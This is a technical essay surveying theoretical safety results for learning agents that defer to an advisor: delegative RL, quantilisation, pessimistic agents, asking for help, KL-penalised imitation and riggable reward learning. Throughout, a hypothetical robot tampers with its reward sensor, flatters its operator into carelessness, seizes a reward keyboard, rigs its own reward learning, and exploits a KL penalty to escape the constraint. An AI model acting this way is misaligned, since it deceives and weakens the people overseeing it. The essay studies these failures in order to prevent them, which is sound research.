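Kosoy's theorem about a sane advisor assumes that the person advising the AI never does lasting damage. Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilisation, asked in the comments on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. To tell which actions are catastrophic, the advisor would have to understand a good deal of the AI's reasoning, including its model of the world.

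Kosoy replied that people may well act sanely when left to themselves, but not when they take over halfway through an AI's plan. Even if they would have taken every step so far, they can't see the AI's reasons. Kosoy's remedy was the diary that also came up in the discussion with Shah. Taylor gave the example of an AI building a nuclear reactor while its advisor doesn't know how reactors work. If the AI has to explain the reactor in the diary first, she said, this is essentially transparency. Kosoy agreed but saw an advantage, because the transparency follows from limiting the AI to what the advisor might do, and nobody has to engineer it separately.

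They also disagreed about how people have avoided traps so far. Kosoy tentatively suggested that humanity lives in favourable surroundings, where one person or a small group can't easily ruin things for everybody. In this view, history resembles episodic learning with one human life per episode. Taylor cited ozone-damaging chemicals and nuclear deterrence as cases where people had to think ahead. Kosoy replied that people acted on ozone only once some damage was apparent.

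Kosoy then suggested that exploration might proceed in layers, where a cautious policy rarely falls into traps and what it learns makes a more powerful policy safe. Taylor didn't object to studying environments where this works, but she didn't expect the real world to be one of them. If she is right, an advisor's record of avoiding catastrophes is weak evidence about what the advisor will do once an AI makes much more powerful actions available.

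### A danger that is already there

An advisor may also understand a danger but be unable to stop it. Suppose the service robot works in a building with a leaking gas valve. Each step until someone closes the valve carries a δ = 1/1,000 chance of an explosion, after which all rewards are 0. One step of idling now loses 0.0008 of long-term value, a thousandth of 0.8. Because this loss doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, a sane advisor can't idle even once. The advisor has to close the valve by the quickest route, and an advisor who can do that doesn't need the robot's help.

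Kosoy conceded in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that this makes the theory unsuitable for its ultimate purpose, modelling an AI that mitigates catastrophes. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (delegative reinforcement learning), a 2017 follow-up, tries to fix this.

Kosoy divides the states of an MDP into safe, dangerous and corrupt states. Served and Idle are dangerous while the valve is open and safe once it is closed. Tampered is corrupt either way. A *mitigation policy* has zero probability of moving from a dangerous state to a corrupt one, or of leaving the safe states once it has reached them. It is *proper* if it is also certain to reach a safe state eventually, and its *mitigation time* τ̄ is the average number of steps this takes.

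In dangerous states, the definition tolerates two kinds of leak:

- With probability δ per step, the environment may do anything at all, whatever action the agent takes.
- With probability δ per step, the advisor may take any action at all, including *tamper*.

Kosoy applies the conditions for sanity to an imaginary case without the leaks, in which the building can't explode and the advisor has no lapses. This advisor must not enter corrupt states, leave the safe states or do lasting damage, and must follow one particular optimal mitigation policy with probability greater than ε at each step. Idling is acceptable again, because a wasted step does no harm in the long run when the building can't explode.

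The advisor must still be fully sane once the danger is over. Kosoy considers this assumption reasonably realistic. It requires only that the agent can bring about some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse and that contains no further catastrophe the advisor could not avoid. The arrangement may involve the agent's destruction, after which every action is optimal because none has any effect.

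### How the regret depends on the danger

With t as the horizon, the theorem states that

regret ≤ constant · [max(δt, 1) · (τ̄/t)^(1/4) + τ̄δ]

The last term is the risk that even the best policy faces before it reaches safety. The factor (τ̄/t)^(1/4) is the same fourth-root loss as for the sane advisor, except that it now grows with the mitigation time. The factor δt is roughly the expected number of catastrophes over the horizon if nobody intervenes.

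This last factor comes from a part of the proof that pushes the agent to reach a safe state quickly. Kosoy gives each hypothesis a twin in which every safe state gives a reward of 1 and no dangerous state gives more than 1/2. A hypothesis and its twin look the same until the agent reaches a safe state, so the agent must do well under both until then. If its regret under the twin is ρ, it spends at most on the order of ρt steps in dangerous states. Each of those steps carries a risk of δ, so the total risk is at most on the order of δρt. As in the earlier theorem, the proof replaces corrupt states with a trap.

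When the average time between catastrophes is much shorter than the horizon and mitigation is quick, the bound simplifies to δ · τ̄^(1/4) · t^(3/4), up to a constant. With a horizon t of a million steps and a mitigation time τ̄ of ten, this expression is 0.56 if a catastrophe strikes every 100,000 steps on average (δ = 1/100,000). If one strikes every 10,000 steps, it is 5.6, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore covers catastrophes that come slowly relative to the agent's learning but still too fast for the advisor to avoid them all.

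### A keypad with a million codes

Kosoy's own example works like a keypad that controls the gas valve. The display holds up to n binary digits, and the keys are 0, 1 and delete. Once the display is full, pressing either digit enters the code. The right code ends the danger permanently, and a wrong one causes the catastrophe at once. Every other press carries a risk of δ. All states pay 1 except the one after the catastrophe, which pays 0. (In Kosoy's terms that state is "safe", since there is nothing left to prevent.)

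The advisor can recognise the right code but can't recall it. Until the display is full, the advisor presses the three keys at random. If the display shows the right code, the advisor enters it with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit. If the display shows a wrong code, the advisor deletes a digit unless it lapses, which happens with probability δ.

Kosoy sets δ to n⁻⁵ and the horizon to n⁶, and lets n grow. In an example where n = 20 and the advisor enters the right code half the time, there are about a million possible codes, catastrophes happen every 3.2 million steps on average, and the horizon is 64 million steps. If the robot has eight candidate codes, it types them one after another and delegates each time the display is full, up to ten times per code.

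| Who works the keypad | Steps needed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the code | 21 | 1 in 160,000 |
| The robot, with eight candidates | fewer than 500 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| The advisor alone | about 84 million on average | about 97% |

The advisor fails because the search takes about 26 times as long as the average wait for a catastrophe. The robot can type a whole candidate without wandering off, and it relies on the advisor only to recognise the code.

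The robot also needs the list of eight codes. Kosoy keeps the number of hypotheses fixed while n grows, so the agent always starts with a short list. A robot that considered all million codes equally likely would also need millions of steps, about as long as the average wait for a catastrophe. In this example, the agent averts a catastrophe that its advisor can't avert, partly because the agent's prior already contains something the advisor doesn't know or can't use.

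As n grows, the advisor's chance of catastrophe approaches 1, while the agent's is at most on the order of n^(−1/4). Even with a constant factor of 1, this bound is about 0.47 at n = 20 and reaches 0.1 only at n = 10,000, when the horizon is 10²⁴ steps. Kosoy later worked out how the regret depends on the number of hypotheses, but only for the setting without catastrophes.

Kosoy notes that the digits on the display can also be seen as a plan, which the advisor approves or rejects. The agent then resembles Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which does what its overseer would approve of, but the agent here seeks approval only because of the consequences.

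### Small errors that add up

Both versions of the theorem require a finite MDP. Kosoy's counterexample with actions a, b and c shows that an advisor who never lapses can still do great harm if the environment is not a finite MDP. The agent earns nothing until it commits by taking action c. Its reward then depends on how often it had taken the correct action, which is a in one world and b in the other.

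With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the best plan is to press the correct button 693 times and then commit. This plan has a value of 0.25, and one wrong press before committing lowers that value by only about 0.00036.

For environments like this, Kosoy suggests two conditions for sanity. The advisor must take an optimal action with at least some fixed probability, and its probability of taking an action that loses x must be at most e^(−βx), where β can grow more slowly than the horizon. With β = 100, the second condition limits the probability of committing on the first step to about 10⁻¹¹, but limits the probability of a wrong press only to 0.96. The advisor may therefore toss a coin between a and b at every step.

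The advisor's timing can reveal which button is correct, so Kosoy's claim that the agent can't tell the two worlds apart until someone commits isn't quite right. An agent that has pressed a 693 times can delegate the next step. If a is the correct button, the advisor commits. Otherwise it waits, since correct presses can still raise the share. But no advisor of this kind commits before step 693, so the agent learns nothing earlier. It gets 0.25 if its guess was right and at most 0.094 if it was wrong, even if it switches buttons at once. The average is 0.17, and no mixture of presses does better. Kosoy's conclusion that the pair is unlearnable still holds, because the agent loses nearly a third of the attainable value in at least one of the worlds, however long the horizon.

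An operator's judgement could erode in the same way. Suppose each flattering remark from the robot makes the operator slightly less critical, and the damage appears only when the operator has to make an important decision. An advisor who considers one remark at a time sees a loss no larger than a wasted step.

A finite MDP can describe this if its states record how far the operator's judgement has declined. Suppose true reward falls from 0.8 to 0 in ten equal and permanent stages. Each remark then lowers long-term value by 0.08, and a sane advisor never makes one. With 1,000 stages and a horizon of 1,000 steps, a remark lowers it by 0.0008, as much as losing one step of service would. The definition still forbids the remark because the loss is permanent, but the advisor now has to notice losses as small as those a sane advisor was supposed to be able to ignore. In the counterexample, the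 number of stages grows with the horizon, and the definition no longer forbids the remark.

Kosoy considered a stricter condition that would also rule out small losses in the distant future, but thought it might demand too much of the advisor. The alternative was *incomplete models*, hypotheses that describe only part of the environment and leave the rest to an arbitrary opponent.

### Staying close to the advisor

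In April 2018, Kosoy extended Taylor's quantilisation to MDPs. The agent no longer needs a sane advisor, but there is a cost to departing from a reference policy σ, for example the advisor's. Let Zπ(s) be the discounted share of time that a policy π spends in state s. Suppose the observed reward R exceeds the true reward by at most η on average when the advisor acts, and the agent doesn't know in which states. In the worst case, the whole error is in the state whose share of time the agent has increased by the largest factor. The *quantilal* policy therefore maximises

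Σ over states s of Zπ(s) · R(s) − η · (the largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s))

The result is a lower bound on the true reward the agent will earn.

In the running example, the advisor never tampers, so Zσ(Tampered) is 0 and any visit to Tampered would make the penalty infinite. The robot therefore never tampers, and for η below about 0.3 it always serves. Its share of time in Served is then roughly twice the advisor's.

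If the advisor tampers by mistake once in a million steps, then with γ = 0.99 it spends about 0.0001 of the discounted time in Tampered. The reading there is too high by 1, so η is also about 0.0001. The quantilal robot still serves almost all the time, but it tampers about twice in a million steps. It already spends about twice as much time in Served as the advisor does, so it can also double the advisor's time in Tampered without increasing its penalty, and doing so raises its measured reward. Its true reward is about 0.7998 per step. The method tolerates an advisor with occasional lapses, but the agent can repeat those lapses more often than the advisor makes them.

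Since the penalty depends on where the agent spends its time, it also covers damage that builds up over many steps, provided the advisor rarely lets it build up. The penalty doesn't help when the advisor's own errors accumulate, as they do in the commit example. Suppose the states record how many times each button has been pressed. An advisor who tosses a coin has less than one chance in ten million of reaching 60% correct presses by step 693. An agent allowed to exceed the advisor's shares by a factor of a million would still reach 60% less than one time in ten.

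*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. One set of constraints makes these shares consistent with the transition probabilities, and another sets them to zero wherever the advisor never goes. Each remaining state also has an inequality that accounts for the possibility that the whole error is in that state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose some actions at random.

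These results are about planning, so they assume the agent already knows the transitions and the advisor's policy. Kosoy planned to combine them with delegation so that the agent would learn both. This would remove the sanity condition, but regret would be relative to the quantilal value instead of the best possible value. The bound would also include a term proportional to the rate at which the advisor falls into traps. Kosoy hoped to add the treatment of catastrophes afterwards.

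Kosoy does not seem to have published such a theorem. A later sketch, "timeline-driven" delegative learning, keeps the advisor. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* notes that it still needs people to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated probabilities of success. Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposed a different protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which aims to learn the user's values and act on them. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a separate theory of agents.

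Other researchers have obtained guarantees for a related problem. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, so small risks accumulate. A payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds gives a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The paper proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the class of possible mentor policies is learnable and the agent can transfer knowledge between similar inputs, both the regret and the rate of asking can tend to zero. The paper doesn't measure regret against a quantilal value, so it doesn't supply the theorem Kosoy had planned.

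Kosoy's wider programme remains active. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to a January 2026 call for applications to work with Kosoy. According to a later comment on the 2023 overview, the programme has more open problems ready for work than researchers to take them on. Kosoy's most recent posts as of April 2026 include a joint paper with regret bounds for models that assign each decision a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The paper develops the idea of incomplete models that Kosoy raised after the commit counterexample, but for decision-making in general. The planned combination of quantilal control with delegation is not among those posts.

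## Deferring to a mentor without a model of corruption

Kosoy's agent stays out of corrupt states because its hypotheses mark which states are corrupt. If every hypothesis marks the wrong ones, the agent has no protection. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) doesn't use such marks. It avoids causing anything that has never happened before, such as tampering with a sensor. Cohen and Hutter call the advisor a mentor, as do most later researchers on the problem.

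### The worst of the plausible worlds

The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of *world-models* and a prior over the policies its advisor might follow. A world-model gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history. The set of world-models must contain the true world, but situations need not repeat and mistakes may be irreversible.

At each step the agent ranks the world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. These are the plausible worlds. It rates each policy by its value in whichever plausible world is worst for that policy, and prefers the policy with the highest rating:

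pessimistic value = max over policies π of (min over plausible worlds ν of the value of π in ν)

To decide whether to delegate, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the advisor according to their probabilities, and computes what that advisor would earn in that world. It delegates if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. It also delegates whenever the pessimistic value is zero, because then every option might be ruinous.

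The model has only observed rewards, with no separate true rewards, so for the service robot the "true world" is the one that correctly predicts a reading of 1 in Tampered.

Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of 0.91 to this world and 0.03 to each of three ruin worlds. In the first ruin world, all readings drop to 0 forever as soon as anyone serves. In the second, this happens as soon as anyone idles, and in the third, as soon as anyone tampers. With β = 0.98, all four worlds are plausible, so every action has a worst-case value of 0 and the robot delegates. If the advisor serves and the reading is 0.8, this rules out the first ruin world. Serving now has a worst-case value of 0.8, so the robot can serve without help.

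The robot can't rule out the ruin world for tampering, because that world makes the same predictions as the true world until somebody tampers. So the robot never tampers, however long it runs. With β = 0.9 it would have tampered on its first move, because the true world alone has a probability above 0.9 and predicts excellent readings in Tampered.

The general theorem works in the same way. Let E be any event, such as tampering, and let w be the prior probability of the world that matches the true one until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. Then

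P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1−β)/w

The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The set of world-models only has to contain the ruin world for E, and Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can detect within slightly tighter limits.

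Kosoy's reduction also gives corrupt states a reward of 0 forever, but it requires someone to specify which states are corrupt. Here no one has to, because the agent's set of worlds already contains a version of the true world in which tampering is fatal, along with a version in which each other simple enough event is fatal.

This generality can require a β very close to 1. If the ruin world for E has a prior probability of one in a million and the designers will accept a 1% risk, β has to be 0.99999999. At that level the agent also guards against many worlds in which something harmless is fatal, and it has to wait for the advisor to refute them. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of delegating tends to zero for any fixed β, and that in the limit the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the advisor's. But they give no rate for either, and they note that traps make regret bounds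 impossible in environments this general. The agent is also a mathematical ideal, since nobody can compute its beliefs for a rich set of worlds.

Matching the advisor is a lower limit, and the agent can do better. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the advisor picks heads (reward 1) or tails (reward 1/2) with equal probability. The agent eventually picks heads more than half the time, whatever β is. The robot with β = 0.98 also serves at every step it controls, although its advisor idles half the time.

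### When the advisor goes first

The theorem makes an exception for steps on which the advisor acts. Suppose that *serve* and *idle* lead out of Tampered, and that the advisor once tampers by mistake. The reading is 1, which rules out the world in which tampering is fatal. The robot now has good evidence that tampering leads to high reward, and it returns to Tampered at the first opportunity. Tampering a second time is still unprecedented, but a world in which only the second time is fatal takes a longer program to describe and would probably start with a lower probability. A hypothesis that marks Tampered as corrupt doesn't have this weakness, because the robot ignores the readings it gets there.

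A manipulated advisor can do the same damage. The advisor's policy may depend on the whole history, so an operator who approves of anything after enough flattery is an admissible advisor. The theorems still hold in that case, but they guarantee only that the agent does as well as the flattered operator would, and that operator may cause any catastrophe while in control.

The agent does have some protection against starting the manipulation itself. Making a remark that will probably push the operator's judgement below half its normal level is an event, and if that event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it. This covers gradual decline better than Kosoy's definitions do, because even a slow decline crosses each level for the first time at some step. But the protection works only if a program within the limits could recognise that step, and it doesn't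 help if the advisor's own action crosses the level.

Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to wireheading in an informal appendix. An agent might consider two worlds that fit its experience equally well. In one, its reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard in Oxford; in the other, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent judges that plan by the second world, where the operators would be displeased, and leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter warn that a reassuring argument of this kind needs more rigour than a worrying one. The belief that protects the agent is also false, because its reward readings would go up if it seized the keyboard, so its safety depends on never testing that belief.

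### Safe for a lifetime or safe in the limit

In an earlier post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen had asked whether anyone could prove an agent safe for its whole lifetime. He had just shown that a different agent was safe in the limit. His reason for doubting that more could be proved involved an agent that correctly treats its observations as evidence of what humanity wants. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny positive probability that they produce that sequence. The probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than 1. Cohen said he would happily accept this risk, and that he was asking what designers should try to prove.

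Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically", since its regret bound holds at finite horizons. This doesn't contradict Cohen, because a cosmic ray could also make Kosoy's agent tamper, and neither the regret bound nor the later theorem about pessimism gives a probability of exactly 1. Another commenter made a similar point about the title, arguing that a value learner should at least have a bound on how likely it is to be far from optimal by a given time.

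Kosoy also explained whose beliefs a guarantee can refer to. The corollary in Kosoy's earlier essay on inverse reinforcement learning refers to the advisor's beliefs. It shows that building such an agent is the best available strategy from the advisor's point of view, so those beliefs have to be good. Cohen and Hutter's theorem refers to the actual world, but it depends on how much probability the agent initially gives to the relevant ruin world, so the agent's prior has to be good.

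For environments beyond finite MDPs, Kosoy proposed assuming that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take very long. Another commenter objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption may hold approximately.

### Advice that carries over to similar situations

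Both guarantees rely on Bayesian inference over a set of hypotheses. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent instead needs a measure of how similar two situations are. At each of T steps, it sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either acts or asks. The objective is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each step. The agent never observes these chances and learns only what the advisor would do.

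Advice carries over through an assumption called *local generalisation*. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a on input x, and let m(x) be the advisor's action on x. Then for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′)

Following the advice for a nearby input is thus nearly as safe as following the advice for the actual one. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be roughly right for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, a good representation would place the two spots far apart. The agent has to compute distances in that representation but doesn't have to construct it.

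Local generalisation isn't enough to escape the earlier impossibility result, that an agent must keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that result by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. The agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action has an average risk of 0.000025, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000, while the advisor would certainly have survived.

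The construction needs an advisor whose behaviour follows no pattern from one section to the next. The positive result therefore assumes that the agent knows a class of policies containing the advisor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm has two parts:

1. A standard learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the advisor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that gave the wrong answer.
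2. Before taking the action the learner proposes, the agent finds the nearest earlier input on which it asked for help as unfamiliar and the advisor took that same action. If that input is too far away, it asks again.

The first part limits how often the agent differs from the advisor, and the second limits the harm when it does. The total regret can therefore tend to zero even though the agent asks less and less often.

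That paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows that a version of the same algorithm does so, even with infinitely many states. The agent never sees the chances of catastrophe, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and one run satisfies the bound for every definition of catastrophe that obeys local generalisation. The proof can therefore define "catastrophe" afterwards as reaching some particular set of states. If no such definition makes the agent much worse than the advisor, the two must spend their time in similar states and earn similar rewards. More precisely, the agent's total loss of reward is at most T+1 times its total regret in the catastrophe problem.

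As in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, nobody has to say in advance which states are bad. Here, the loss per step and the rate of asking the mentor both shrink roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension, so they shrink more slowly in higher dimensions. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Dimension n | Share of steps spent asking, T = 1 million | Longer horizon needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
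| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 53% | about 4 million times |

In one dimension the loss shrinks at the same fourth-root rate as Kosoy's. In ten dimensions the bound is close to useless, and a realistic description of a robot's surroundings has far more than ten. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Kosoy's bound grows with the number of hypotheses, so they seem to be mistaken when they criticise it for growing linearly with the number of states.

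These theorems require an advisor who always gives the same answer to the same input, so the service robot's usual advisor doesn't fit them. Suppose instead that the advisor always serves. The robot asks on its first step and serves from then on. If the learner ever proposed *tamper*, the robot would find no earlier case of the advisor tampering and would ask, so it never tampers. Because the robot doesn't use rewards, the reading of 1 in Tampered doesn't affect its choices, but it also can't improve on its advisor. With an advisor who always idles, it would idle forever at 0.2 per step and have no regret.

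### An advisor who changes

Both of these papers assume that the advisor follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current input. An operator who answers differently after a month of flattery violates this assumption, unless the input records how the flattery has affected the operator.

Suppose the robot flatters its operator into carelessness. The first paper compares the agent with the advisor on the inputs the agent encounters, so the careless operator becomes the standard, and the robot incurs no further regret for doing equally badly. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with an advisor who starts in the same state and acts alone. If that advisor would never have become careless, everything the robot loses through the operator's carelessness counts as regret. This improvement comes from the definition of regret alone.

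However, the robot would have to see the operator's state of mind. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state, and list this as a limitation. If an alert operator and a worn-down one look the same to the robot, it will get different answers for the same input, and no policy in the class will fit them all. The proof fails if there are many such inconsistencies, because it relies on a bound for learners whose class contains a perfect match for the advisor. It needs that bound because the usual one, which doesn't require a perfect match, is too weak to give sublinear regret in an MDP.

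### Staying close to an imitation

An agent could avoid questions altogether by learning to imitate the advisor from recorded behaviour and then not straying far from the imitation. Developers commonly fine-tune language models this way, with a penalty for moving away from a model trained to predict human text. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which for a single choice is

KL(agent ‖ imitation) = Σ over actions a of P_agent(a) · log₂(P_agent(a) / P_imitation(a))

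It measures, in bits, how much evidence the agent's behaviour gives that the agent, rather than the imitation, was acting. If the agent is certain to take an action that the imitation takes with probability p, this evidence amounts to log₂(1/p) bits.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that such a penalty can fail when the imitation is a cautious Bayesian one. They first observe that an agent can be infinitely far from the advisor even when the agent is close to the imitation and the imitation is close to the advisor.

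The running example shows how this can happen. The advisor never tampers, but an imitation learned from limited data can't assign tampering zero probability. Suppose the imitation serves and idles with probability 0.4995 each and tampers with probability 0.001. Tampering deliberately then adds about 10 bits to the robot's penalty, once. Afterwards the robot can copy the imitation with no further penalty and remain in Tampered, because every action there leads back to it. Serving without ever idling adds about 1 bit per step. Under a lifetime limit of 10 bits, the robot can therefore either serve well for ten steps or get a permanent reading of 1, and a robot that maximises observed reward will tamper. If the penalty used the advisor's actual policy, the penalty for tampering would be infinite. Kosoy's quantilal policies would have a similar problem if they used a learned model of the advisor.

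More data would reduce the 0.001 in familiar situations, but the main theorem is about unfamiliar ones. Let E be an event that has never happened and that a short program can describe, such as the robot's step counter reaching one million. For every model of the advisor, there is another that behaves identically until E and then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. If the second model's program is Δ bits longer, its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's. Data collected before E cannot change that ratio. So when E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitation's probability is on near-optimal pursuit of reward, and the agent can switch to that for a penalty of about Δ bits.

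Δ is the sum of the lengths of four programs, which describe the reward, the event E, a search procedure, and a number that sets the search's target value. The last length is the hardest to estimate. If the total were 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte of code, a budget that let the robot serve properly for 10,000 steps would also let it take over its reward channel.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is careful because its beliefs include worlds that match the true one until something new happens. The imitation's beliefs similarly include advisors who match the real one until something new happens, but this uncertainty helps a reward-maximising agent, which can exploit any behaviour that the imitation hasn't ruled out.

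More training data helps only because simple events stop being new once they have occurred, so the next new event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to how self-driving car developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

It is less clear how much of this applies to real systems. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable policy and favours short programs. It implies danger only if near-maximal reward requires unsafe behaviour and the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent against Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this, with results they call bad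 but not catastrophic. They say the experiment doesn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple, which the theorem assumes.

Other penalties can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. By this measure, a robot that tampers with probability 0.01 can stay within 0.01 of a perfect copy of the advisor.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the advisor would do. In principle this removes the doubt that the agent exploits, but the imitator is uncomputable in practice and they could not test it. Asking for help also gives the agent a chance to manipulate the person who answers, which it can't do to people whose behaviour was recorded before it started acting.

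Another option is to imitate people without adding a reward maximiser. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, and explain why they think each fails. Their conclusion is compatible with the 2024 result, where the danger comes from the reward maximiser. However, the service robot would earn no more reward by pure imitation than by leaving everything to the advisor.

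## Influence over the reward-learning process

An agent that only imitates its advisor can do no better than the advisor. To do better, it has to work out what people want and pursue that in its own way. Designers usually first fit a reward function to people's judgements, then train an agent on the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent can act on the people it is learning from, as the sandwich drone does when it badgers its owner into saying "home".

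### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

Suppose a run lasts a fixed number of steps. A complete history h lists every action and observation in the run, and a reward function R gives each complete history a number. A *reward-learning process* is a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function after each complete history. The agent picks the policy with the highest value by Dewey's formula for a value learner, with R in place of the utility function U. The history affects this value in two ways, because it determines both the number each R gives and the probability of each R. The agent can therefore raise the value either by acting in ways that score well under the probable reward functions or by making reward functions that give high scores more probable.

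In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The banker reward function yields 10 and the doctor reward function yields 1, because it is easier to do well as a banker. What kind of learning process this is depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | uninfluenceable |
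| each "banker" or "doctor", equally likely and independent | unriggable but influenceable |
| the mother "banker", the father "doctor" | riggable |

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. When the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask. A process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the run.

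Being *uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. Each environment μ must come with its own probabilities P(R | μ), which the agent can't affect, such that

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent then learns about its reward only by learning which environment it is in. Its actions affect how much it learns, but don't change the facts it is learning about. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect its actions to shift those beliefs in a direction it chooses.

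The parents who answer independently show that the converse fails. The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't rig the result. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no probability for the banker function is consistent with what the child learns. It would have to be 1, because a child who hears "banker" from the mother may be in this environment and is certain of the banker function. It would also have to be 0, because a child who hears "doctor" from the father may be in it too and is certain of the doctor function.

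An agent can still influence an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 if its own side loses. Whether or not it does so, the chance that it ends up rewarded for a white win is a half, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's earlier post *Uninfluenceable agents* traces the problem to agents that randomise their own preferences. For example, an agent that thinks its owner is equally likely to give either of two instructions could toss a coin instead of waiting for the owner to decide.

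Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so an uninfluenceable process can still lead to bad behaviour. For example, the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess process also produces a player that loses on purpose.

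The reward functions in such a counterpart can also be strange. In the example of the parents who answer independently, the reward function when both say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. This rewards the child for doing badly as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. When the parents disagree, the reward function is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. A child who has heard one "banker" averages the two cases and gets exactly the banker function.

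*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that unriggable processes the agent can influence generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. The child's process is unriggable only while the two possible disagreements between the parents are equally likely. If the child overhears that the mother favours banking and the father medicine, it can again choose its reward.

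### Worse by every standard

Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. Scored by the answer it receives, the child gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father, so it asks the mother. But asking the mother is worse than asking the father under both functions, scoring 9 instead of 10 under the banker function and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor function.

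Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, and prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. With a riggable process, an optimal agent will do it for some relabelling of the candidate reward functions, meaning a replacement that preserves their weighted averages. Whether an agent with a riggable process sacrifices reward therefore depends on which reward functions the designers choose.

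The service robot can fail in the same way. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the robot learns from what the advisor says at the end. In Served or Idle, the advisor gives the true rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. In Tampered, the advisor approves of everything, so the robot learns that every state was worth 1. Suppose tampering also drains the battery, which subtracts 5 units of reward under either reward function. The table shows average reward per step.

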